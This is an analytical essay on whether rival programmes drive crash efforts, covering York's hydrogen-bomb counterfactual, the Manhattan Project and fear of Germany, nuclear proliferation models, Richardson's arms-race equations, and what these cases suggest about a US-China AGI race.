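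Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. York, a physicist, had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have kept improving its ordinary atomic (fission) bombs. He then described two alternatives that differ only in when the Soviet Union tests a true hydrogen bomb.

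| | What happened | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash programme begins | January 1950 | After August 1953 | After August 1953 |
| US tests a 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| USSR tests a bomb of a few hundred kilotons, partly powered by fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
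| US tests a hydrogen bomb of several megatons | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| USSR tests a hydrogen bomb of several megatons | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| Who is ahead | US by three years | US by roughly one to three years | US by two months to USSR by five |

The Soviet bomb test of August 1953 is the turning point in both alternatives. The design could not be scaled up to the power of a true hydrogen bomb, and the Americans would already have had a fission bomb at least as powerful as the Soviet one. But they would have detected the test, seen that it involved fusion, and begun a crash programme. In reality, a little under three years passed between Truman's decision and the first American hydrogen bomb test. The same interval from August 1953 gives York's latest date, April 1956. He thought the work would probably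 have gone faster, because by 1953 scientists had better computers, more theory and test results from fission bombs boosted with a little fusion fuel.

York concluded that waiting for a Soviet test would at worst have meant rough parity. A few months either way would hardly have mattered, because building a large number of usable weapons usually takes several years after a first test, and the United States could produce them faster. The United States also had about 3,000 nuclear weapons in 1955, against about 200 for the Soviet Union. At best, restraint might have delayed hydrogen bombs until leaders more interested in arms control were in power on both sides. York put the chance of this well below even but thought it worth the small risk.

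York's counterfactual is clear, since he states which decision changes and gives dates for what follows. But it changes more of history than it seems to, because to refuse, Truman would have had to be less afraid of the Soviet Union or better able to resist political pressure. His scientific advisers had recommended refusing, and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, agreed with them. But at the final meeting Truman is said to have asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, on hearing that they could, to have made up his mind within minutes. The secretaries of state and defence and powerful members of Congress also favoured going ahead.

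Cotenability is a bigger problem. York believed that the American test of 1952 encouraged Soviet scientists by showing that a better design existed, and that its fallout may have given them clues. If he was right, the worst alternative is too pessimistic, because it removes the American test but leaves the Soviet date unchanged. Soviet accounts later suggested that Soviet scientists had bungled the fallout analysis, which makes the worst alternative more plausible and the long Soviet delay in the most probable alternative less so. York's assumption that Moscow would have ignored American restraint has held up better. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote that Stalin's government would have seen such restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

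York also assumed, from how the United States usually reacted to Soviet advances, that the August 1953 test would have set off an American crash programme. He took for granted that a visible threat from a rival produces a large programme. But Eisenhower, who was president at the time, responded to Sputnik four years later without starting a race to the Moon. A bomb that could destroy American cities would probably have alarmed him more than a satellite did, but if he had hesitated for a year, the Soviet Union could have been well ahead in York's worst alternative.

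Carr might have suspected York of finding what he hoped to find. In the preface to his 1976 book on the debate, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), York wrote that American policy had driven the technological arms race faster than the country's security required. But he had spent much of the 1950s running a laboratory that designed hydrogen bombs, so the conclusion did not flatter his career. He also worked out a worst case as well as a probable one, so readers could reject his optimism about the Soviet delay without rejecting the rest of his argument.

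The historian Alex Wellerstein questions the American dates. The hydrogen bomb became practical only in March 1951, a little over a year into the crash programme, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out how a small fission explosion could ignite a much larger fusion one. Wellerstein asks whether they would have found the design without the programme. York's calculation partly allows for this by giving the later crash programme as much time as the real one had, but it assumes that scientists would have had the crucial idea just as quickly. If they had taken a year longer, the American test could have come as late as April 1957, and in the worst alternative the Soviet Union would have led by 17 months. That lead goes beyond rough parity, though the United States would still have had far more weapons. Wellerstein broadly accepts York's view that the country would have been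 safe.

The Korean War might also have revived the programme long before August 1953. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, less than five months after Truman's decision, and American military spending rose sharply. A president who had refused the Super in January could well have approved it that summer. If the work had then taken as long as it actually did, the United States would have tested its first hydrogen bomb in the spring of 1953, about five months later than it did but still before the Soviet test that York expected the Americans to wait for.

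## The atomic bomb: whether fear of Germany started the project and kept it going

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a state-led effort to build AGI, including the one a congressional commission proposed in 2024. American scientists pressed for an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, but they tested theirs more than two months after Germany surrendered. Fear of Germany may therefore explain why the project started but not why it continued.

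### From a letter to a crash programme

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, in December 1938. Physicists soon saw that each split might release particles that would split more atoms, and that this chain reaction could power a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he had drafted with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist. Einstein wrote that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable and that he believed the German government was supporting the research.

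Roosevelt heard about the letter in October and set up a committee on uranium. In *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's history, Gosling (2010) puts the first government funding at $6,000, in February 1940. Wellerstein, in a history of the same name, estimates that the government spent about $15 million on fission research between 1939 and 1941. In 1944 the army spent that much on the project every six days.

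For two years, fear of Germany produced only a modest research programme. Vannevar Bush, who organised American science for the war, doubted that a bomb was worth the scientists and materials it would need. In May 1941 a committee of American scientists told him not to expect one before 1945.

British scientists changed his mind. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, had calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to examine the idea. In July 1941 the committee estimated that ten kilograms would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. It added that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no country would want to be without such a weapon, an argument that would have applied even without a German project.

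In the summer of 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant travelled from Britain to find out why the Americans were doing so little. He won over several leading scientists, including Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. In October Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt, who approved more research but not production. The United States entered the war in December. In June 1942 Roosevelt approved Bush's plan to start building plants, and in December he approved an all-out effort that Bush expected to cost $400 million.

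Compton, who ran the plutonium research in Chicago, wrote to Bush on 22 June 1942 that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had seen no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German scientists were as good as American ones and might have started earlier. The warning also helped his case for more resources, but his fear seems to have been genuine, and his colleagues shared it. The memo cannot have persuaded Roosevelt to approve the June plan, because he had approved it five days earlier.

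### How much fear of Germany explains

The refugees were already afraid of Germany in 1939. The main change by 1942 was that Bush and Roosevelt now believed a bomb would work. Their confidence also made the threat look worse, since anyone who thought the Americans could build a bomb had to assume the Germans could too.

Roosevelt also had reason to want the bomb because it might help win the war. *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) quotes a March 1942 memo in which Bush told him that using the bomb might decide the war, and that it would be "an exceedingly serious matter" if the enemy succeeded first. Either reason alone might have been enough. But the bomb might not work, and a country that only wanted to win the war had surer ways to spend its money. The prospect of Hitler having the only atomic bombs made the risk of failure much easier to justify.

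Fear of Germany also justified paying extra for speed. Nobody knew which method of separating uranium-235 would work best, so the army built enormous plants for two of them at once, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. By Wellerstein's figures, the two plants took 52 percent of the project's budget.

If a trusted spy had told Roosevelt in the spring of 1942 that Germany was not trying to build a bomb, the war, the refugees and the British calculations would all have stayed the same. Roosevelt would probably have kept paying for research and perhaps for small plants. He is less likely to have given the project priority over ships and aircraft, or let it use so much of the army's steel and construction labour. The project's timing and scale therefore probably depended on the fear of Germany, and without that fear there might have been no crash programme.

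Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* describes a much bigger hypothetical change, in which better economic policy in the early 1930s keeps the Nazis out of power. Germany then starts no world war, its scientists stay at home, and nobody in America pushes for a crash programme. This scenario is plausible, but it removes the war and the refugee scientists along with the German threat, so it cannot separate their effects.

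Wellerstein calls the wartime bomb an "unexpected and improbable outcome". Bush reported directly to Roosevelt, who approved the programme apparently without consulting anyone else. Wellerstein thinks a few more officials with a say could easily have delayed or stopped it. Roosevelt paid for the project through secret channels, so in 1942 only a handful of people had to be persuaded by the threat. This differs from the usual argument that governments need a rival to win over a reluctant legislature. They also approved the project expecting a much lower cost than the final $2 billion, which was five times Bush's estimate.

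### Why Germany declined

German officials faced a similar choice in early 1942. They judged that a bomb was possible but would cost too much and take too long to affect the war, and they thought it very unlikely that the Americans would succeed. They kept a small project to develop a nuclear reactor. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites an estimate of 10 million marks for Germany's entire wartime nuclear budget. At the 1940 exchange rate, that was $4 million, less than the Americans spent on their bomb project in two days in 1944.

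Germany therefore had the science and a war to win, but little fear that its enemies would get the bomb first. Its refusal supports the idea that this fear was decisive in the American decision. However, Germany's economy was less than half the size of America's and its factories were within range of Allied bombers, which could also explain the refusal. Cost cannot be the whole explanation, since Germany spent 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, which Popp and colleagues estimate strained its economy about as much as the Manhattan Project strained America's.

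The comparison also depends on what the Germans knew. Wellerstein thinks they understood the prospects well and made a reasonable decision about resources and risk. Popp and colleagues argue that nobody in Germany worked out how a bomb would function, as Frisch and Peierls did in a few days, so officials never had a proper basis for a decision. If Popp and colleagues are right, Germany may have declined to pursue a bomb more because it lacked knowledge than because it lacked fear.

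Popp and colleagues also used American records to estimate what Germany could have built. They rule out a uranium bomb because a plant like Oak Ridge, which cost about $1.2 billion and used close to 1 percent of American electricity, would have used about 3 percent of Germany's and been an easy target for bombers. A plutonium bomb would have been cheaper because a reactor can make plutonium from ordinary uranium. Germany would have had to start a large, well-organised project by about the middle of 1940 to have a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but it had just defeated France and saw no need for such a project.

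Even then, Germany's odds would have been poor. Popp and colleagues note that Germany made less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the whole war, while a single American pilot reactor held 100 tonnes. German scientists would also have had to separate plutonium from highly radioactive waste, probably in underground caverns. If this estimate is right, Germany had already missed its only chance by the time Compton warned of bombs in 1943, and Roosevelt started a crash programme in response to a danger that had passed or had never existed.

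### What the Allies knew, and when

The evidence about Germany improved gradually, while the American project kept growing.

| When | What the Allies concluded about Germany | The American project at the time |
|---|---|---|
| August 1942 | Peierls and a colleague, studying German journals in Britain, find little cause for alarm | The army is taking over |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German project is going nowhere | The army is building plants in Tennessee and Washington state |
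| January 1944 | General Groves agrees that a German bomb is unlikely but will not rule it out | Spending averages $2.5 million a day over the year |
| February 1944 | Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, tells a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race" | Plant construction continues |
| June 1944 | Stimson tells some of the same members that America "had been" in a race | The workforce peaks at about 125,000 in the middle of the year |
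| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Alsos intelligence mission in Europe, finds that Germany has no bomb and no early prospect of one | Scientists are struggling to design the plutonium bomb |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders | The first test is two months away |

Some British scientists may have known earlier than the table suggests. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates their discovery to the summer of 1943 and adds that they made no great effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what they were told.

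The British had good evidence. They had a spy inside a German scientific publishing house, and they found it suspiciously easy to keep track of Werner Heisenberg, the physicist most likely to lead a bomb project. But this evidence could not rule out a hidden factory. In January 1944 Groves told the British that reports of German uranium supplies, and of German scientists' early interest in fission, had to be "explained away" before he could safely ignore the danger. He wanted near certainty because an atomic attack would have been so terrible, and he apparently did not feel he had it until the Allies captured Germany's scientists and materials in spring 1945.

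Popp and colleagues point to publicly available clues. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the scientists a bomb project would have needed. In March 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb-design laboratory at Los Alamos, examined a newly published German paper on uranium. It suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that they might have published it to mislead. A lack of papers could also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he correctly guessed that the United States was working on a bomb.

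Stimson's two briefings suggest that officials did not need the German threat to justify continued funding. If they had, they would have had good reason to repeat the February warning in June. Instead, Stimson described the race as something in the past, and Bush told the members of Congress that America was probably well ahead. The project spent more than $250 million between the two meetings, and the members did not end its funding after the second. By then, the German threat served mainly to explain why the government had started the project.

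Most of the scientists were told much less, because Groves divided up information so that people knew only what their own work required. Makhijani argues that Groves used the fear of a German bomb to drive them on. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani that until Germany surrendered, he had believed it was the first target. The German threat may have motivated scientists for longer than it helped the project get money.

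### Why the project carried on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the project in December 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he wrote four decades later, he explains that he no longer had a reason to be there once it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Security officials forbade him to discuss his reasons with colleagues. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the familiar story of an ethical resignation is too simple. Even so, Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist to leave for this reason.

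Rotblat recalled that other scientists stayed mainly out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral doubts and were happy to let others decide how to use their work. But the scientists' reasons for staying only partly explain why the government kept paying them.

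Continuing the project is weak evidence that anyone was reasoning badly. By late 1944 the plants were largely built and Groves expected bombs within a year, so someone who ignored the money already spent could still have decided that a decisive weapon was worth the remaining cost. Sunk costs are still a possible explanation. People often finish a project because they have already spent a great deal on it, even when the result is not worth the remaining cost.

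The money already spent gave officials a personal reason to finish the bomb. Makhijani quotes a War Department official who joked that if the project succeeded, Congress would not investigate it, and if it failed, Congress would not investigate anything else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Harry Truman, who became president the following month, had tried to investigate the project as a senator. These worries would have made it hard to cancel the project, and perhaps hard not to use the bomb.

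Popp and colleagues also think that by 1944 the project's cost and complexity had given it too much momentum to stop. "Momentum" covers several different things here. Contractors had orders to fill, Groves had first claim on scarce materials, and thousands of people were good at jobs that existed nowhere else. All of this would make a project hard to stop, but it does not explain why officials kept treating speed as essential.

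The war with Japan explains why the project kept going. On 5 May 1943, more than a year before the Allied landings in France, a committee that included Bush and Groves discussed where to use the first bomb. Most members favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. In the second half of 1943 the project chose the B-29, an American aircraft intended for the Pacific, to carry the bomb. In April 1945 Groves wrote that the target "was always expected to be Japan".

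"Always" is probably too strong. The discussion in 1943 was speculative, and Roosevelt might well have used a bomb on Germany if one had been ready early in 1945. The committee preferred Japan because the Germans might learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode, which shows how seriously it still took the German project. But from at least 1943, the people in charge had a use for the bomb that did not depend on Germany.

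Japan was an enemy, but nobody at Los Alamos seems to have feared a Japanese bomb, so Japan did not replace Germany as a rival that might gain a dangerous lead. The programme began as a way to deter Germany and became a way to attack Japan. Bush had seen the difference in June 1943, when he told Roosevelt that the project's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind.

The Soviet Union is a better candidate for a substitute rival. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In 1954, Groves testified that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge. The Cold War had made that easy to claim by then, but Rotblat's story suggests it was not just hindsight. According to CERN Courier, fear of a post-war nuclear arms race was also replacing fear of Germany among some of the scientists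 by 1944. Fear of an arms race could be a reason either to finish the bomb or to seek an agreement to control it.

Spending fell rapidly only after the autumn of 1945, once Japan had surrendered. This fits the idea that the war as a whole, rather than the German bomb project, kept the programme so large. The timing is not conclusive evidence, because construction had finished by then and even a continuing arms race would have cost less for a while. The United States went on making bombs, and in 1947 the army handed the work to a permanent civilian agency. The Soviet Union, which may have been a minor reason for the haste of 1944, became the main reason to keep a nuclear weapons programme in peacetime.

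### Whether another rival would have served

Without Germany, the United States would have had no rival to race for the bomb in 1942. Few people thought Japan could build one, and the Soviet Union was an ally fighting for survival. As late as 1949, American analysts expected the first Soviet bomb to be years away.

Later programmes show whether other states would have built the bomb for reasons other than fear of a rival. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) sets out three explanations. In the security model, governments build nuclear weapons to counter a foreign threat, especially a nuclear one. In the domestic politics model, scientists, armed services or politicians want the weapons for their own purposes, and a foreign threat is only an opportunity to pursue them. In the norms model, the weapons are a symbol of a modern and important state, as a national airline can be.

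The Soviet Union fits the security model best. It had begun a small project during the war, helped by spies in Britain and America. In August 1945, after Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told the project's leaders that the balance had been destroyed and that a bomb would "remove a great danger from us". A crash programme followed, and the first Soviet test came four years later. The Soviets were responding to a real American programme, which the Americans had built while racing a German one that barely existed.

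Britain is harder to classify, because distrust of an ally and concern for national standing seem to have mattered at least as much as the Soviet threat. In the security explanation, as Sagan describes it, Britain and France needed their own bombs because America might not risk a Soviet nuclear attack to defend them. But British ministers decided to build a bomb in January 1947, more than two years before the Soviet Union had one. The United States had cut Britain off from nuclear information the previous summer. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a British bomb with a Union Jack on it, partly because he was tired of being lectured by his American counterpart.

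France is Sagan's main example of the norms model. It tested its first bomb in 1960, and Charles de Gaulle, by then president, saw nuclear weapons as part of what made France a great power. West Germany was closer to the same Soviet army and did not build a bomb, which suggests that the threat alone was not enough. The comparison is imperfect because West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons.

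Sagan warns against starting with a decision to build a bomb and then looking for the threat that "must" have caused it. India shows how misleading this can be. China defeated India in a war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. American intelligence thought India could test one within a few years, but Indian officials argued about it for a decade. Indira Gandhi approved a test in 1974, when her government was unpopular, without involving senior defence officials in the decision. Her public support rose by a third in the following month. Sagan admits that nobody can be sure of her motives, but a frightened government would probably have moved faster and consulted its generals.

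South Africa, by contrast, built six bombs but dismantled them after the Cold War, when the threat had faded. President de Klerk said the danger from Soviet-backed forces had gone. This fits the security model, but his government was also preparing to give up white minority rule and may not have wanted its successors to inherit nuclear weapons.

*Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation* defends the security model against Sagan, arguing that security concerns also shape domestic politics and norms. They often do. For example, Gandhi's test would have been less popular if Indians had felt safe from China and Pakistan. But if every domestic motive is treated as an indirect security motive, no evidence could count against the theory.

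These cases suggest that some state would eventually have built an atomic bomb without fear of Nazi Germany, but they are weaker evidence of when. Every later programme began with the knowledge that a bomb would work, and Soviet scientists also used stolen American designs. Wellerstein notes that the Manhattan Project, which did most of its work in three years, is still the fastest nuclear weapons programme. Without the American crash programme, the others would probably have started later and taken longer.

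### What writers on AI take from the case

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, uses the project as a warning in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). Belfield discusses Szilard alongside Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who worked on nuclear strategy during the missile gap. Both men disliked nuclear weapons but helped to speed up the arms race because they believed that a totalitarian enemy was ahead. Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and worries that AI researchers will one day push for an AGI crash programme against a rival that is not racing.

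Belfield wants governments to find out whether a rival programme exists before they start their own, for example by tracking computing power or noticing when leading researchers stop publishing. Belfield also warns researchers not to trust secrecy too readily, since it can protect a mistaken belief from criticism, and reminds them that no crash programme can succeed without researchers. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), which Belfield wrote with a colleague, makes a similar case to governments.

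Readers of Belfield's essay raised two good objections. The first was that Belfield was judging with hindsight, since nobody in 1942 could be sure that Germany was not building a bomb, and a wrong guess could have been disastrous. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew, which shifts the criticism from the 1942 decision to the failure to reconsider it in 1944. The second objection was that Belfield had chosen two cases in which people overestimated a rival and said little about cases in which they underestimated one, such as the first Soviet bomb. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and did not claim to show which mistake was more common.

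The essay also gives Einstein's letter too much credit. It describes the letter as advocating a Manhattan Project, but Einstein asked for much less, and two years of modest research followed. Frightened scientists could get the government's attention, but they could not get a crash programme until other scientists showed that the bomb was practical. A technical advance in AI could likewise persuade a government that already fears China to start a crash programme, so AI researchers who want to prevent a race may have less control over it than Belfield hopes.

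In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen asks what a country would do after winning. If the United States built AGI a year before China, China would know that it was possible and race to copy it. Branwen wants advocates to say how they would use that year, and suspects that they have no plan they would be willing to carry out. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, and Branwen thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked what they would do after winning once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects.

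Branwen goes too far in calling the German rationale a "propaganda lie" by that stage, at least with regard to Congress. In June 1944 Stimson described the race with Germany to a few members of Congress in the past tense, and Bush told them that America was probably well ahead. Branwen is also wrong if he means that nobody thought about the future. Bush and Oppenheimer expected an arms race and hoped for international control of atomic energy, a hope Stimson came to share. But they did not make the project wait for an agreement, and none was reached.

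The comparison with AI is also limited because the government was the only possible buyer of an atomic bomb in the 1940s. DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium reactors, accepted a fee of one dollar on top of its costs. No company would have built Oak Ridge to make a profit, so without the government there would have been no bomb. AI companies already have customers, so they would have reasons to develop AGI even without a state programme.

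The Manhattan Project also had a clear end point. On 16 July 1945 the scientists set off a bomb in the New Mexico desert, and everyone there could see that it worked. There is no agreed test for AGI, so a government running a crash programme to build it might not know when to stop, and would find it hard to show that a rival had not already succeeded. Goudsmit's team could look for a German bomb project by searching laboratories and testing river water for radioactivity, because almost nobody in 1944 had an innocent reason to run a large reactor. An inspector looking for a secret AGI programme in China would find data centres full of chips, most of them used for ordinary business.

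## Whether the American and Chinese programmes drive each other

American officials point to China when they ask for money for AI, and Chinese officials point to the United States. Each country's programme may be growing because the other's is. Both could also be growing because AI has become much more useful. Budgets would rise together in either case, but only a country that was reacting to its rival would cut spending if its rival did.

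### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who began studying the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. For the first country, *k* measures how strongly it reacts to its rival, *a* how much the burden of its own arms holds it back, and *g* the impulse to arm that would remain if the rival had no arms. For the second country, *l*, *b* and *h* measure the same things. Richardson called *g* and *h* grievances, but they can cover any motive that doesn't depend on the rival's level of arms, including economic growth.

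Suppose *x* and *y* are American and Chinese public spending on AI in billions of dollars a year, *a* and *b* are 1, *k* and *l* are 0.5, and *g* and *h* are 10. If both countries start at $10 billion, each adds 0.5 × 10 − 10 + 10 = $5 billion in the first year. The yearly increases then shrink to $2.5 billion, $1.25 billion and so on, and spending settles at $20 billion each. If the United States stopped reacting to China, *k* would be 0 and American spending would settle at $10 billion. China would still react to the United States, and its spending would settle at $15 billion. The American programme would therefore still exist if it didn't react to China, but at half the size.

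Spending settles in this example because the cost burden outweighs the reactions (*ab* is greater than *kl*). If *k* and *l* were both 1.2, each country would answer a dollar of the other's spending with $1.20 of its own, and both budgets would climb until one country ran out of money or changed its mind. Richardson did not think leaders had to behave like this. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) quotes him as saying the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

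### Why budgets rarely reveal a reaction

Suppose a technical breakthrough persuades both governments that AI is worth 50% more. The table shows what happens in two hypothetical cases, one where the countries react to each other and one where they don't.

| | Both countries react | Neither reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction (*k* and *l*) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Impulse before the breakthrough (*g* and *h*) | $10bn | $20bn |
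| Each country's spending before | $20bn | $20bn |
| Impulse after the breakthrough | $15bn | $30bn |
| Each country's spending after | $30bn | $30bn |
| American spending if China then cut its own to $10bn | $20bn | $30bn |

An analyst who saw only the budgets could not distinguish the two worlds and might take the parallel rise from $20 billion to $30 billion as proof of a race. The difference appears only if one country cuts its spending for its own reasons. Events that affect only one country are rare in AI, because researchers publish their results and companies copy one another's products within months. Wars can also affect both countries at once. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how armed forces in many countries moved money into autonomous systems after drones proved decisive in Ukraine. If the United States and China both did so, they may have been learning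 from Ukraine rather than reacting to each other.

Richardson tested the equations on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for them. But Smith points out that spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, or because both countries are responding to a third.

Later tests have mostly found little evidence that rivals drive each other's military spending. *Arms Race Modeling* (Majeski and Jones, 1981) examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as racing and found that in most of them the two sides' spending moved independently. In the rest, Richardson's equations still fitted badly. *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2008) used data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003 and found that rivals' spending had an effect on a country's own spending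 too small to distinguish from zero. In a version that left out most members of NATO and the former Soviet bloc, total spending by the neighbours and regional powers that affected a country's security did have a clear effect. This suggests that governments respond more to a dangerous region than to a particular enemy.

India and Pakistan are the best example of a Richardson race. Their spending fitted the equations fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around when both countries tested nuclear weapons. Even for the Cold War, the results are ambiguous and depend on how analysts set up the test.

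These failures are weak evidence that countries ignore their rivals. *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) concludes that the strength of a reaction is unlikely to stay constant over time, which makes it hard to measure even when it is real. Smith adds that an analyst can keep changing the measure of arms, the period and the method until the result confirms what they already believed. For AI, there are only a few years of data, and much of the military spending is secret. It is more useful to examine what prompted particular decisions.

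### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. Two countries could therefore end up in a race even if neither planned to attack. Suppose the United States develops AI to find and fix flaws in the software of its own power grid. The same AI could find flaws in China's grid. Chinese planners cannot see which use the Americans intend, so they build something similar, and American planners then face the same uncertainty about them. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for the two look alike. Much military AI meets at least the second condition.

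*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* applies the same reasoning to AI in smaller wars. It treats the claim that those wars speed up the development of military AI as more certain than the claim that this faster development feeds a great-power arms race.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that American companies currently seem to have more motive and ability to develop powerful AI than the US government does. The Pentagon can buy what they make, and in 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Chinese planners who want to know what the American armed forces will have in three years therefore have to watch private laboratories. China could react strongly to American AI even if the US government spent nothing on it, and a treaty that limited only government budgets would not reassure China much.

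A rival can also change the form of a programme without changing its budget. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The probability that its AI is safe equals the care it took. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

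If there are two teams and each knows the other's ability, the leader's care equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took any more care, the follower would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake. A leader who is 0.3 ahead would therefore have a 30 percent chance of building a safe AI if enmity were 1, and a 60 percent chance if it were 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities. That seems to count against the idea that better intelligence about rivals would calm a race. But their teams have already decided to race, whereas a government with good intelligence might learn that there is no race to join.

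Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly argues that democracies can slow down AI development only by as much as they lead China. Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). In the 2016 model the necessary lead is equal to enmity, so Americans who came to fear China more would need a bigger lead before they felt able to take full care.

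Qian argues that Americans respond more to their beliefs about Chinese AI than to measurements of it. Tests keep showing that Chinese models are months behind, but people who expect China to win point to its engineers and electricity. Of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot make up for the advanced chips that China lacks.

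Richardson's equations can allow for mistaken beliefs. If Americans in the earlier example always thought Chinese spending was 50% higher than it was, American spending would settle at $28 billion instead of $20 billion. China would react to the real American increase and settle at $24 billion, a fifth more than it would have spent without the American mistake, but still well below the $36 billion that Americans imagined.

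### Chinese programmes before the chip controls

The 863 programme, China's first big high-technology programme of the reform era, was partly a reaction to the American Strategic Defense Initiative. President Reagan announced that missile-defence plan in March 1983 with the Soviet Union rather than China in mind. On 3 March 1986 four senior Chinese scientists with experience of nuclear, satellite and optical work wrote to Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader. They warned that the United States, Western Europe and Japan were all investing in new technology and that China would fall behind. Deng gave his approval two days later, and the programme was named after the year and month of the letter.

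This case comes closer than most to isolating the effect of a rival's programme, because Reagan's missile defence plan did not follow from a breakthrough that would have excited both governments anyway. But China responded with a broad research programme rather than a missile shield of its own. The government planned to spend about 10 billion yuan over 15 years, or roughly 0.06 percent of China's 1986 output a year, on seven fields, including biotechnology, energy and new materials. The programme included AI through work on intelligent computers and robots. Deng had been trying to modernise the economy since 1978, and most of the seven fields had obvious civilian uses. China was also on fairly good terms with Washington in 1986, so the United States was at least as much an example to follow as a threat.

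Washington scaled back its missile-defence plan in 1993, but the 863 programme continued until 2016. The American plan probably explains the timing of the four scientists' letter. Without it, European and Japanese programmes might have prompted a similar letter a little later, and a government set on economic growth would probably have funded much of the research.

People often credit AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, with prompting China's 2017 AI plan. It beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in May 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". In October 2016, the White House had published a report on the future of AI and a national research strategy. In July 2017, China's State Council, or cabinet, announced that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

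Chinese AI policy began before both AlphaGo's match in Seoul and the American reports. The State Council made AI a priority of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, eight months before the match. Chinese ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, five months before the White House reports. The match and the reports may still have persuaded Chinese leaders to give AI its own national plan and set higher targets. That plan described AI as a new focus of international competition.

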